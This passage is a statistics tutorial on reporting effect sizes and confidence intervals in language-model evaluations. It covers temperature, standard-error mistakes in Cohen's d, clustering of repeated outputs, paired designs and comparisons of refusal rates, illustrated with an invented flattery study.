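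Lowering the temperature can move variance from the part that averaging repeated answers reduces to the part that it doesn't. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of the answers adds 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, and the answers add none. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a researcher who collects one answer per question gains nothing by lowering the temperature.

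The average score can change as well. If the chance of being right varies evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model averages 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Two copies of the same model could therefore score 8 percentage points apart if one is run at temperature 0 and the other at temperature 1.

Saynova and colleagues found that low temperature reduces spread, while Miller shows that it can increase the spread between questions. Both are right because they describe different designs. When a researcher repeats one prompt, the only spread comes from random variation between outputs, so lowering the temperature removes it and makes d very large. When a researcher uses many different prompts, the spread between prompts remains and may grow or shrink. For most comparisons, it is best to run both conditions at the temperature at which people will use the model.

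### When the denominator is a standard error

Some very large values of d come from dividing by the SE instead of the SD. With 200 outputs per condition, this mistake multiplies d by √200, or about 14.

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni tested whether a few worked examples in the prompt help models sort news articles into four topics. They gave five models the same 200 articles, with zero to eight examples, and scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses articles on a topic or wrongly assigns articles to it.

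Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.866, for which Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 10.98. Two examples also raised Gemini Flash Lite's score from 0.886 to 0.922, with a d of 1.70 and a p-value of 0.23. Dwivedi and Soni classify any d above 1.2 as "very large", but they describe Gemini's gain as modest.

With 200 articles per condition, a d of 1.70 gives a t statistic of 1.70 × √100 = 17 and a p-value close to zero, so a d of 1.70 and a p-value of 0.23 can't both be correct.

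Dwivedi and Soni attribute the 10.98 to near-zero variance in Llama's results without examples, but their other figures contradict this. Each answer is scored 0 or 1, so the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of right answers. This SD is largest when p is 0.5, and Llama's score was 0.525. The 95% interval for that score, from 0.461 to 0.589, is also the widest they publish. Although the temperature was 0, the results could still vary across the 200 different articles.

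The figures fit a calculation that used the SE. A 95% interval is about 3.92 SEs wide, so Gemini's SE, calculated from the published intervals, was about 0.021 without examples and 0.020 with two. Dividing the improvement of 0.036 by these SEs, pooled in the usual way, gives a d of 1.8, close to the published 1.70. The same calculation gives 2.3 for GPT-4o-mini, where the published d is 2.14, and 12.1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

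The table below treats each macro-F1 score as if it were the proportion of right answers. The two should be close here because the four topics are about equally common. The pooled SD for Gemini is then 0.29, and d is 0.036 / 0.29 = 0.12.

| Model | Score without examples | Score with examples | Published d | Recalculated d | Recalculated p | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.866 | 10.98 | 0.80 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
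| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.897 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.922 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The recalculated values of d give p-values almost identical to the published ones, which Dwivedi and Soni calculated separately by shuffling the predictions between conditions. This is strong evidence that the published values of d are about 14 times too large, though it doesn't prove exactly how the mistake happened. Two further values, 8.1 and 5.3, describe models that did worse with examples. Dividing by the SE gives 10.4 and 6.7 for these, a looser match, so the software may have calculated the spread in some other way.

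The correction changes the conclusions for some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B still improved by 34 points out of 100, which is a large gain. The effects for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini fall from "very large" to below 0.2, which agrees with Dwivedi and Soni's description of the gains as modest.

A reader can often spot this mistake by dividing the raw difference by d to recover the denominator. For Gemini, 0.036 / 1.70 is 0.021. When a model gets about 90% of its answers right, the SD of its right-or-wrong scores is about 0.3, so 0.021 can't be their SD.

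### A d of 9.69 from four people

Very small samples can also produce a very large d, even when the calculation is correct. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks users about their task and then writes a detailed prompt. In a pilot study, four people each worked on a complex task, first with an ordinary chatbot and then with the system. Two raters checked how many of ten recommended elements, such as constraints and an output format, each prompt contained. The average rose from 42.5% to 91.3%, with SDs of 6.5 and 3.0 percentage points, so d was 9.69.

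The raw difference of 48.8 points is itself large. The system is designed to add elements like these, so its prompts predictably contained nearly all of them and differed little from one another. The d of 9.69 reflects this consistency as much as the size of the improvement.

Sankar and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the d of 9.69. A small-sample correction lowers it to 7.05, and dividing by the SD of the four paired differences gives 5.38. The same change of denominator raises d for the participants' workload ratings from 2.60 to 3.95. They explain that an SD from four people is very imprecise, and that 9.69 does not mean the true effect is nine SDs. They treat the direction of the change, which was the same for all four participants, as their main evidence, and decline to use these values of d to plan a larger study.

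The interval for the raw difference is more useful. Sankar and colleagues give a bootstrap interval of 41 to 57 percentage points, but bootstrap intervals from four observations are too narrow. A t interval calculated from their published figures runs from about 34 to 63 points. Even the low end of that range would be a big improvement in the number of elements.

### Raw units or standard deviations?

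Thom Baguley's *Standardized or simple effect size* (2009), an article for psychologists, recommends raw differences for most purposes. It argues that unreliable measurement, a restricted range of scores and differences in study design distort standardised effects. All three affect comparisons of AI behaviour. A noisy judge model lowers d, as Hedges's result on measurement error implies. A low temperature or a narrow set of prompts restricts the range and tends to raise d. A study that sends the same prompts to both conditions may divide by a different SD from a study that doesn't.

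Raw differences work best when the units already mean something. From Gupta and Buryi's 83.8 extra tokens, a developer can tell how much more text users will have to read and roughly how much more it will cost. Dividing by the SD would hide that. The same applies to minutes, errors and prices, and to any decision that depends on an amount.

Scores from a judge model are harder to interpret. Few readers know what 8 points of flattery out of 100 looks like, and another judge might use the same scale differently. A researcher can print an output that scored 54 next to one that scored 62, or compare the difference with the effect of a change whose importance is obvious. If telling the model outright to flatter the user raises its score by 40 points, system prompt A's 8-point effect is a fifth as large.

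Raw differences also have limits that d does not fix. In Sankar and colleagues' study, one participant's average rating of the output rose from 2.1 to 5.0 on a scale that ended at 5, so the true improvement may have been larger than the scale could record.

Standardised effects are still needed to combine studies that used different scales and to compare measures with different units. But when the spread differs greatly between models, averaging their values of d mixes differences in behaviour with differences in consistency.

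Researchers can avoid this by using the same reference SD for every comparison, such as the SD of the original model's outputs at its normal temperature. This extends Glass's delta, which uses the SD of a control group, to a whole set of studies. In the flattery example, a reference SD of 11.05 gives an effect of 0.72 however much the outputs in a particular study vary. The choice of reference is still a judgement, so researchers have to state it and use the same prompts and judge each time.

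Reporting both the raw difference and d takes only a few extra words and lets readers work out the spread. If a study reports a difference of 8 points and a d of 3.6, the pooled SD must be about 2.2. A reader who knows that flattery scores usually vary by 10 points or more can ask whether the researcher lowered the temperature, averaged many outputs or divided by the SE.

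## How many independent observations do repeated outputs provide?

In the invented flattery study, every output had its own prompt, so ten outputs under each system prompt gave ten observations. If the researcher instead collected ten outputs for each of the ten prompts, which would cost almost nothing because the replies are short, reporting n = 100 would overstate the number of independent observations. If one prompt asks for feedback on a poem the user is plainly proud of, the model will probably flatter in all ten replies, and an eleventh would add little information. Outputs that resemble one another because they share a prompt form a cluster.

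The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strong the resemblance is. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

If ρ is 0, the choice of prompt makes no difference to the scores and the outputs can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, every output to a given prompt gets the same score, so ten outputs provide no more information than one. A low temperature pushes ρ towards 1 because it removes most of the variation between replies to the same prompt.

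With k prompts and m outputs per prompt, the variance of the overall mean is

between-prompt variance / k + within-prompt variance / (k × m)

Extra outputs shrink only the second term. A researcher who treats all the outputs as independent divides both variances by k × m, which is too much for the first one. The ratio of the correct variance to this naive one is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

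With ten outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 outputs therefore carry about as much information as 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones, and the correct SE is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times the naive one. If the two conditions were identical but used different prompts, a naive test would give a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. When clusters differ in size, their average size reasonably approximates m.

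The table shows how little extra outputs add when there are ten prompts and ρ is 0.5:

| Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 19.8 |

The last column cannot exceed k / ρ, which is 20 here. Twenty different prompts with one output each would reach that limit with 20 outputs instead of thousands.

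Design effects in real studies are often large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in answers that cite sources, collected 2,400 outputs, about 20 for each prompt. With ρ at 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 outputs provided as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are big. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a safety test with 25 prompts per cluster and a ρ of only 0.1 keeps about 29% of its nominal sample size.

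Scoring the same output repeatedly can also yield few independent observations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines models that rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A judge model that misreads an output once tends to misread it again, so averaging its scores reduces only the random part of its error.

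### Standard errors that allow for clusters

Researchers do not need to know ρ in advance to correct the SE. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use routinely:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than SE. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the adjusted standard error is close to SE.

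Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same maths questions in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

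The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one. For DROP it is 9.3, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has much smaller clusters, with about three questions per passage, so clustering reduces its effective sample size only a little.

When every prompt has the same number of outputs, the researcher can get almost the same answer more simply by averaging the outputs for each prompt and treating the averages as the observations. In the example with ten outputs to each of ten prompts, this gives n = 10 per condition and an ordinary t interval with 18 degrees of freedom.

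Prompts that look different can also form a cluster. Researchers often rephrase one question in several ways, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases. The cluster should be the largest group whose members are likely to resemble one another, such as prompts that share a template, document or scenario.

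### One hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how clustering affects a benchmark score. The benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school-level maths word problems, with many variants produced from each template. Qiu had a small maths model attempt every problem in a large pool 64 times, so the model's true average on the pool was known. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems at random from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates, and measured the standard error directly as the spread of scores between draws.

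| Sample | Spread of the score (percentage points) | Coverage of naive 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula used a count of 100 problems each time. With ten templates, it contained the true score only about half the time. Two models with the same ability could easily score 10 points apart.

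The cause is a high ρ of 0.74. About three quarters of the variance in success lay between templates, so a model that could solve one variant could usually solve the others. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the spread by only about 2%.

Some sources of correlation have a smaller effect. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that a typical system's ρ within a project was 0.034. Forty tasks from two projects gave a spread of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for forty tasks drawn at random, so they were about as precise as 26 random tasks. Researchers therefore have to estimate ρ for their own kind of cluster, because a value from another benchmark, or from a model that behaves differently,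 can be far off.

### Why cluster methods fail with few clusters

Resampling whole templates helped in Qiu's study, but the coverage of the resulting confidence intervals still fell to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench, coverage fell from 91% with eight projects to 53% with two and 0% with one.

Clustered standard errors have the same weakness. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that they assume independence between clusters and that their validity is asymptotic, meaning that the theory guarantees it only as the number of clusters grows. With 100 outputs from three prompts, there are only three averages from which to estimate how much prompts differ, and an SD calculated from three numbers is very unreliable. The estimate is also too low on average, because Miller's formula has no correction like the n − 1 in the ordinary SD. Using 1.96 as the multiplier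 makes the interval narrower still.

For clusters of equal size with normally distributed averages, the combined effect is easy to calculate:

| Number of clusters | Coverage of a 95% interval with clustered SE and 1.96 | Multiplier needed with the SE of the cluster averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.71 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 30 | 94% | 2.05 |

An ordinary t interval on the cluster averages uses the multipliers in the last column and restores 95% coverage. But with two or three prompts the interval is so wide that it is nearly useless, because so few prompts provide very little information about prompts in general. With one prompt, no interval can be calculated, however many outputs the researcher collects.

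Information about the differences between clusters then has to come from outside the study. Qiu estimated ρ from 15 other questions and multiplied the naive interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage with ten templates from 54% to 93%. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to do the same for a typical new one, and three were nearly as good. The method worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates reached only 76%. Small pilots are also risky. With six questions instead of 15, the predicted increase in spread was anywhere from 38% too low to 20% too high.

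### What hierarchical models offer

A hierarchical model (also called a multilevel or mixed model) represents each level of the data. Outputs vary around their prompt's average, prompt averages vary around a topic's average, and so on. The software estimates the variation at every level together and calculates an interval that accounts for all of it.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, free software developed at the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models with Bayesian methods. They criticise the usual practice of averaging first and then running a t-test, because it discards the number of outputs in each average and how much they varied. This matters little in a balanced study with numeric scores, where a t interval on the prompt averages uses all the information about the difference between conditions. A hierarchical model is more useful when some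 prompts have 50 outputs and others have two, or when the data have several levels. The institute's announcement of *HiBayES* includes an example in which AI agents always or never solved some tasks. The usual interval for each of those tasks alone would have zero width.

These models also use partial pooling, which moves each prompt's estimate towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the prompt has fewer outputs. Suppose the true prompt means have an SD of 8 points and outputs to the same prompt have an SD of 12. If a prompt's ten outputs average 20 points above the overall mean, its estimate is 20 × 64 / (64 + 144/10) = 16.3 points above the mean. With a single output 20 points above the mean, the estimate would be only 6.2 points above it. This matters when a researcher is looking for the prompts that cause the most flattery, because the most extreme averages tend to come from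 the prompts with the fewest outputs.

The evidence for hierarchical models in small studies is good, but some of it comes from the models' developers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with clustered yes-or-no questions and found that only a Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. With clustered standard errors, coverage was too low in small samples. The simulated data came from the same model and priors that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method. When they also tried settings where the true performance didn't match the prior, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard formulas.

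*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, estimates how much extra reasoning helps an agent. It reports that hierarchical estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling clusters. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior would keep an estimate stable even at a wrong value.

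With few clusters, the model's results depend largely on the prior the researcher chose. Three prompts, for example, provide almost no information about how much prompts differ. A prior based on earlier evaluations is a sensible way to supply that information, which Qiu's pilot also provides. A vague default prior supplies very little, so the interval will be wide.

### Averaging changes d

Averaging outputs also changes the SD, and therefore d. Suppose system prompt A raises flattery by 4 points, and flattery scores vary with an SD of 8 between prompts and 12 between outputs to the same prompt. The variance of single outputs is 64 + 144 = 208, so their SD is 14.4 and d = 4 / 14.4 = 0.28. If the researcher averages ten outputs per prompt, the within-prompt variance falls to 144 / 10 = 14.4, so the SD of the averages is √(64 + 14.4) = 8.9 and d = 4 / 8.9 = 0.45.

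| Observation | SD | d |
|---|---|---|
| One output per prompt | 14.4 | 0.28 |
| Average of 3 outputs | 10.6 | 0.38 |
| Average of 10 outputs | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| Average of 100 outputs | 8.1 | 0.49 |

The model flatters users by exactly 4 extra points in every row, but by Cohen's labels the effect grows from small to almost medium only because the researcher collected more outputs.

A user normally gets one reply, so the d of 0.28 describes what a user sees. The d of 0.45 is based on the average behaviour on each prompt. Either can be right for a given purpose, but readers can't compare a paper's d with another study's unless they know which kind it is. Papers that combine many studies should not mix the two. A paper can define its observation in one phrase, such as "d = 0.45, where each observation is the average of ten outputs to one prompt". If it also gives the between-prompt and within-prompt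 SDs, a reader can calculate d for any number of outputs per prompt.

The researcher estimates the between-prompt variance by subtracting the part due to random variation between outputs from the variance of the prompt averages. In the example this is 78.4 − 144/10 = 64, which gives ρ = 64 / 208 = 0.31. With only ten prompts, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for ρ would run from about 0.14 to 0.63.

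Treating repeated outputs as independent observations causes a worse problem when a researcher calculates both d and n from individual outputs. With ten prompts per condition and ten outputs per prompt, this gives d = 0.28, n = 100 and t = 1.96, with an interval from about 0 to 8 points. The average for each prompt is the independent unit, so the correct figures are d = 0.45, n = 10 and t = 1.01, with an interval from −4.3 to 12.3. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, from the planning stage onwards.

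The same ambiguity affects percentages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a developer's safety test that collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported 4 flagged prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the published numbers do not give the rate per response. If each flagged prompt produced between one and five bad responses, that rate could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

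Independent observations can be hard to count even in a careful design. Gupta and Buryi generated all their outputs at temperature 0. Their baseline condition had no system prompt, and therefore no user profile, so the four baseline outputs for each model and prompt seem to come from identical requests. The 192 baseline outputs would then come from only 48 different requests. Their statistical model lets each prompt have its own average level, which accounts for much of the clustering, but four nearly identical outputs still don't provide four independent observations.

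### Sending the same prompts to both conditions

A paired design removes some of the variance that prompts add. The researcher sends the same prompts to both conditions and analyses the difference for each prompt. A prompt that invites flattery raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the part they share.

Suppose the flattery researcher had used the same ten prompts under system prompts A and B, and had obtained exactly the same twenty scores as before:

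| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 51 | 54 | 59 | 62 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| B | 39 | 45 | 57 | 36 | 51 | 69 | 57 | 51 | 72 | 63 |
| Difference | 7 | 6 | −3 | 23 | 11 | −7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 15 |

The mean difference is still 8. The squared distances of the ten differences from 8 add up to 804, so their variance is 804 / 9 = 89.3 and their SD is 9.45. The SE is 9.45 / √10 = 2.99, compared with 4.94 for the unpaired design. With nine degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.26, and the interval is

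8 ± 2.26 × 2.99, or 1.2 to 14.8

The p-value is about 0.025. The unpaired interval for the same scores, from −2.4 to 18.4, included zero. Without pairing, the researcher would have needed about 27 prompts per condition to get an SE this small.

The gain depends on the correlation r between the two scores for the same prompt, which is 0.64 here. Miller gives a version of the formula that needs only published summaries:

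SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

With SEs of 3.16 and 3.79, this gives 2.99 again. Miller asks authors to report r next to the two SEs, which lets readers calculate the paired interval themselves.

If r were zero, pairing would make the interval slightly wider, because the multiplier is larger with nine degrees of freedom than with 18. A correlation of zero is rare, since prompts that are difficult or provocative for one model tend to be so for another. The researcher must also plan the pairing beforehand. Someone who takes twenty unrelated outputs and matches the lowest score under A with the lowest under B, and so on, will get a correlation near 1 and a very narrow but meaningless interval.

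Arawjo also recommends reporting intervals for paired differences in small evaluations. He advises against calculating them with the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, because nearly all the bootstrap methods in those simulations were overconfident.

### Pairing and repeated outputs work together

Repeated outputs are more useful in a paired design. Pairing removes the prompt effects shared across conditions, and much of the remaining variation is randomness in individual replies, which averaging reduces.

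Return to the example with a between-prompt SD of 8 and a within-prompt SD of 12, and suppose that the true effect of switching from B to A varies between prompts with an SD of 6. With ten prompts per condition, the SE of the difference is:

| | One output per prompt | Ten outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each condition | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Same prompts in both conditions | 5.7 | 2.5 |

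Pairing reduces the standard error by only about a tenth with one output per prompt, because random variation between outputs dominates, but by more than a third with ten outputs per prompt.

The design effect still applies, but ρ is now the share of the variance of the paired differences that lies between tasks, as defined in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing. In the example, ρ is 36 / (36 + 2 × 144) = 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the raw scores. With ten outputs per task, the design effect is 2.0, so 100 pairs of outputs provide as much information as 50 independent pairs.

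In *Who Gets Named*, every prompt went to several models, so each prompt served as its own control when the researchers compared models. The correction for clustering, which widens the standard errors, would have gone in the wrong direction, so they compared models within each prompt instead. When they compared types of prompt, each prompt belonged to only one type, so they had to widen the standard errors using the design effect.

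*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the same pattern in real benchmarks. When two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to be significant. Either pairing the comparison or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang reports that the random variation in answers was usually larger than the variation between questions once the comparison was paired.

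If prompts themselves come in clusters, such as several questions about one document, Miller recommends calculating the difference for each question, then applying the clustered formula to the differences.

### Which d to report for paired data

Paired data allow two versions of d. Dividing the mean difference by the pooled SD of the scores gives d = 8 / 11.05 = 0.72, as before. Dividing it by the SD of the differences gives d_z = 8 / 9.45 = 0.85. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains that the z refers to the difference between the two scores, which is now the unit of analysis.

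The pooled d implies that a random output from A scores higher than a random output from B to an unrelated prompt about 70% of the time. The d_z of 0.85 implies that A scores higher than B about 80% of the time when both answer the same prompt, and in the data A scored higher on eight of the ten prompts.

Pooled d and d_z can be much further apart. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an example in which ten people respond to a word 17 milliseconds faster when a related word comes before it. People's average speeds have SDs of 52 and 57 milliseconds in the two conditions, but the gain has an SD of only 17.7. Dividing the gain by the pooled SD gives a d of 0.31, and dividing it by its own SD gives a d_z of 0.96, so the same result could be read as a small effect or a large one.

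*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* calls d_z an entirely appropriate way to describe changes in paired data. This signal-to-noise ratio shows how consistent the change is. It is also the right figure for planning another paired study, because t = d_z × √n, which gives 0.85 × √10 = 2.68 here.

As a measure of how large the effect is, though, d_z has a serious drawback, because it depends on the correlation between conditions. With the same means and SDs in the flattery study, d_z would be 0.51 if the two scores for each prompt were unrelated, and 1.51 if their correlation were 0.9. An unpaired study has no d_z at all. For most comparisons of AI behaviour, the best choice is therefore to report:

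- the raw difference of 8 points with its paired interval, 1.2 to 14.8
- the pooled d of 0.72, which readers can compare with unpaired studies
- d_z or the correlation, clearly labelled, for anyone planning a similar study

*Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a study of how people associate words with colours, reports two versions for this reason, but the second divides by the average of the two SDs instead of the pooled SD.

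The interval for d also has to reflect the pairing. The earlier interval, from −0.19 to 1.62, is too wide for these data because it treats the groups as independent. Dividing the paired interval for the raw difference by the pooled SD, 11.05, gives about 0.1 to 1.3 for the pooled d. This is slightly too narrow because it leaves out the error in the pooled SD. For d_z, the exact method with nine degrees of freedom gives about 0.1 to 1.6.

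To check a published d against its p-value, a reader also needs to know the study's design. For the pooled d of 0.72, the formula t = d × √(n/2) gives t = 1.62 and a p-value of 0.12. Someone who applied this formula to the paired study would wrongly suspect an error in the reported p of 0.025.

### More outputs, more prompts or more models

The choice of observation also determines what a result applies to. Suppose the observed difference in the last example was 4 points, with the same ten prompts in both conditions and ten outputs per prompt. If the researcher cares only about those ten prompts, the only uncertainty is the randomness of the replies. The SE is √(2 × 144 / 100) = 1.7, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3. If the ten prompts are a sample of the prompts users might send, the researcher must also account for how much the effect varies between prompts. The SE rises to 2.5, the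 multiplier to 2.26, and the interval runs from −1.8 to 9.8. System prompt A produces more flattery than B on these ten prompts, but the study doesn't establish that it does so on prompts in general.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names these two targets separately in its *New Report* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST favours hierarchical statistical models for estimating generalized accuracy because they give narrower intervals when their assumptions hold.

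Sometimes the question is only about a fixed set of prompts. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its chatbot will give a particular legal disclaimer correctly can ask the same question 1,000 times and treat each reply as an observation. But researchers usually choose prompts to represent a broader set, and then each prompt, rather than each reply, counts as an observation.

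The largest source of variation can also be a grouping above the prompt, such as language. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on question answering in several languages. A model's score for one language varied by about 0.7 to 1.5 points (SD) across different random choices and resampled questions, while its scores for different languages varied by 5 to 12 points. A narrow confidence interval from thousands of English questions would therefore be very weak evidence of how a model performs in Hindi or Greek.

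*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated replies from one model share the same parameters and training history, unlike answers from different people, so treating them as independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. A thousand outputs from one model can show precisely how that model reacts to a system prompt, but they provide only one observation about how language models in general react.

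Suppose the researcher tests system prompts A and B on five models and finds differences of 8, 3, 12, −2 and 9 points, each measured with enough outputs and prompts that its own error is negligible. The mean difference is 6 points, with an SD of 5.5 and an SE of 2.5. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9. Collecting more outputs would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from variation between models.

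Even that interval assumes that the five models are a random, independent sample, which is rarely true. Researchers choose well-known or affordable models, and several may come from the same developer. Qiu notes that many systems submitted to SWE-bench share agents or underlying models. If three of the five models in the flattery study were versions of one product, they would form a cluster, and the study would contain closer to three independent observations than five.

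## What should be reported when the behaviour either happens or does not?

Many behavioural tests record only whether a model refused, lied or cheated. Suppose the researcher from the flattery study now counts refusals. The model is given 20 borderline requests under system prompt A and 20 different ones under B, and it refuses 9 (45%) and 3 (15%) respectively.

The researcher could score each refusal as 1 and every other output as 0, and calculate Cohen's d as before. The result is 0.68, but it adds nothing to the two rates. The SD of flattery scores adds information that their mean doesn't contain, but the SD of a yes/no outcome depends only on the rate p. It equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 for A and 0.36 for B. Dividing by this SD only makes equal changes in the rate look unequal. A rise of 10 percentage points gives a d of 0.20 from 50% to 60%, and 0.47 from 0% to 10%.

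The pooled SD also assumes equal variances, but two different rates have different variances unless they are equally far from 50%, as 30% and 70% are. The usual interpretation of d relies on bell curves, which don't apply here. If someone draws one output from each prompt, only A's is a refusal in 38% of pairs and only B's in 8%. In the other 54%, either both outputs are refusals or neither is.

### Four ways to compare two rates

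The difference in percentage points is the simplest measure, 45 − 15 = 30 points. The ratio divides one rate by the other, so the model refuses 45 / 15 = 3.0 times as often under A. The odds ratio does the same with odds, the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals. The odds are 9/11 under A and 3/17 under B, and their ratio is 4.6. Cohen's h is the difference between the rates after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

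h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

With the angles in radians, this gives 1.471 − 0.795 = 0.68.

| Rates compared | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 15% | 30 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 3% and 1% | 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 99% and 97% | 2 | 1.02 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

The difference is the same in the last three rows, although a change from 1% to 3% triples the number of bad outputs and a change from 49% to 51% barely alters it. The ratio separates those cases, but it is 3 for both 3% against 1% and 45% against 15%. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The model refuses 3.0 times as often under A as under B, but it complies only 1.5 times as often under B as under A. Counting compliance instead of refusal only inverts the odds ratio, from 4.6 to 1/4.6. However, readers tend to mistake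 the odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and the two are close only when both rates are low.

An h value is hard to picture because the same value can describe very different changes. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki and colleagues used h for the models' yes/no reports and called the effects small because every h was below 0.5. The largest was 0.49, in a follow-up that told the models how the score was computed. That could be a rise from 0% to 6% or from 50% to 74%, and few people would call the second rise small.

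Cohen's h is useful for planning because its standard error is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) whatever the rates are, so the sample size formula for d also works for h. Detecting a true h of 0.68 with 80% power takes about 35 outputs per condition, so the refusal study, with 20, is too small. For reporting, the best main measure is the difference in percentage points, with both counts beside it. The ratio of the two rates is also useful when the behaviour is rare.

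### Intervals for one rate and for a difference

The textbook interval for a rate adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the SE is √(p(1 − p)/n) and p is the observed rate. For 3 refusals in 20, this gives −0.6% to 30.6%, even though a rate cannot be negative. The formula fails because it calculates the SE from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one.

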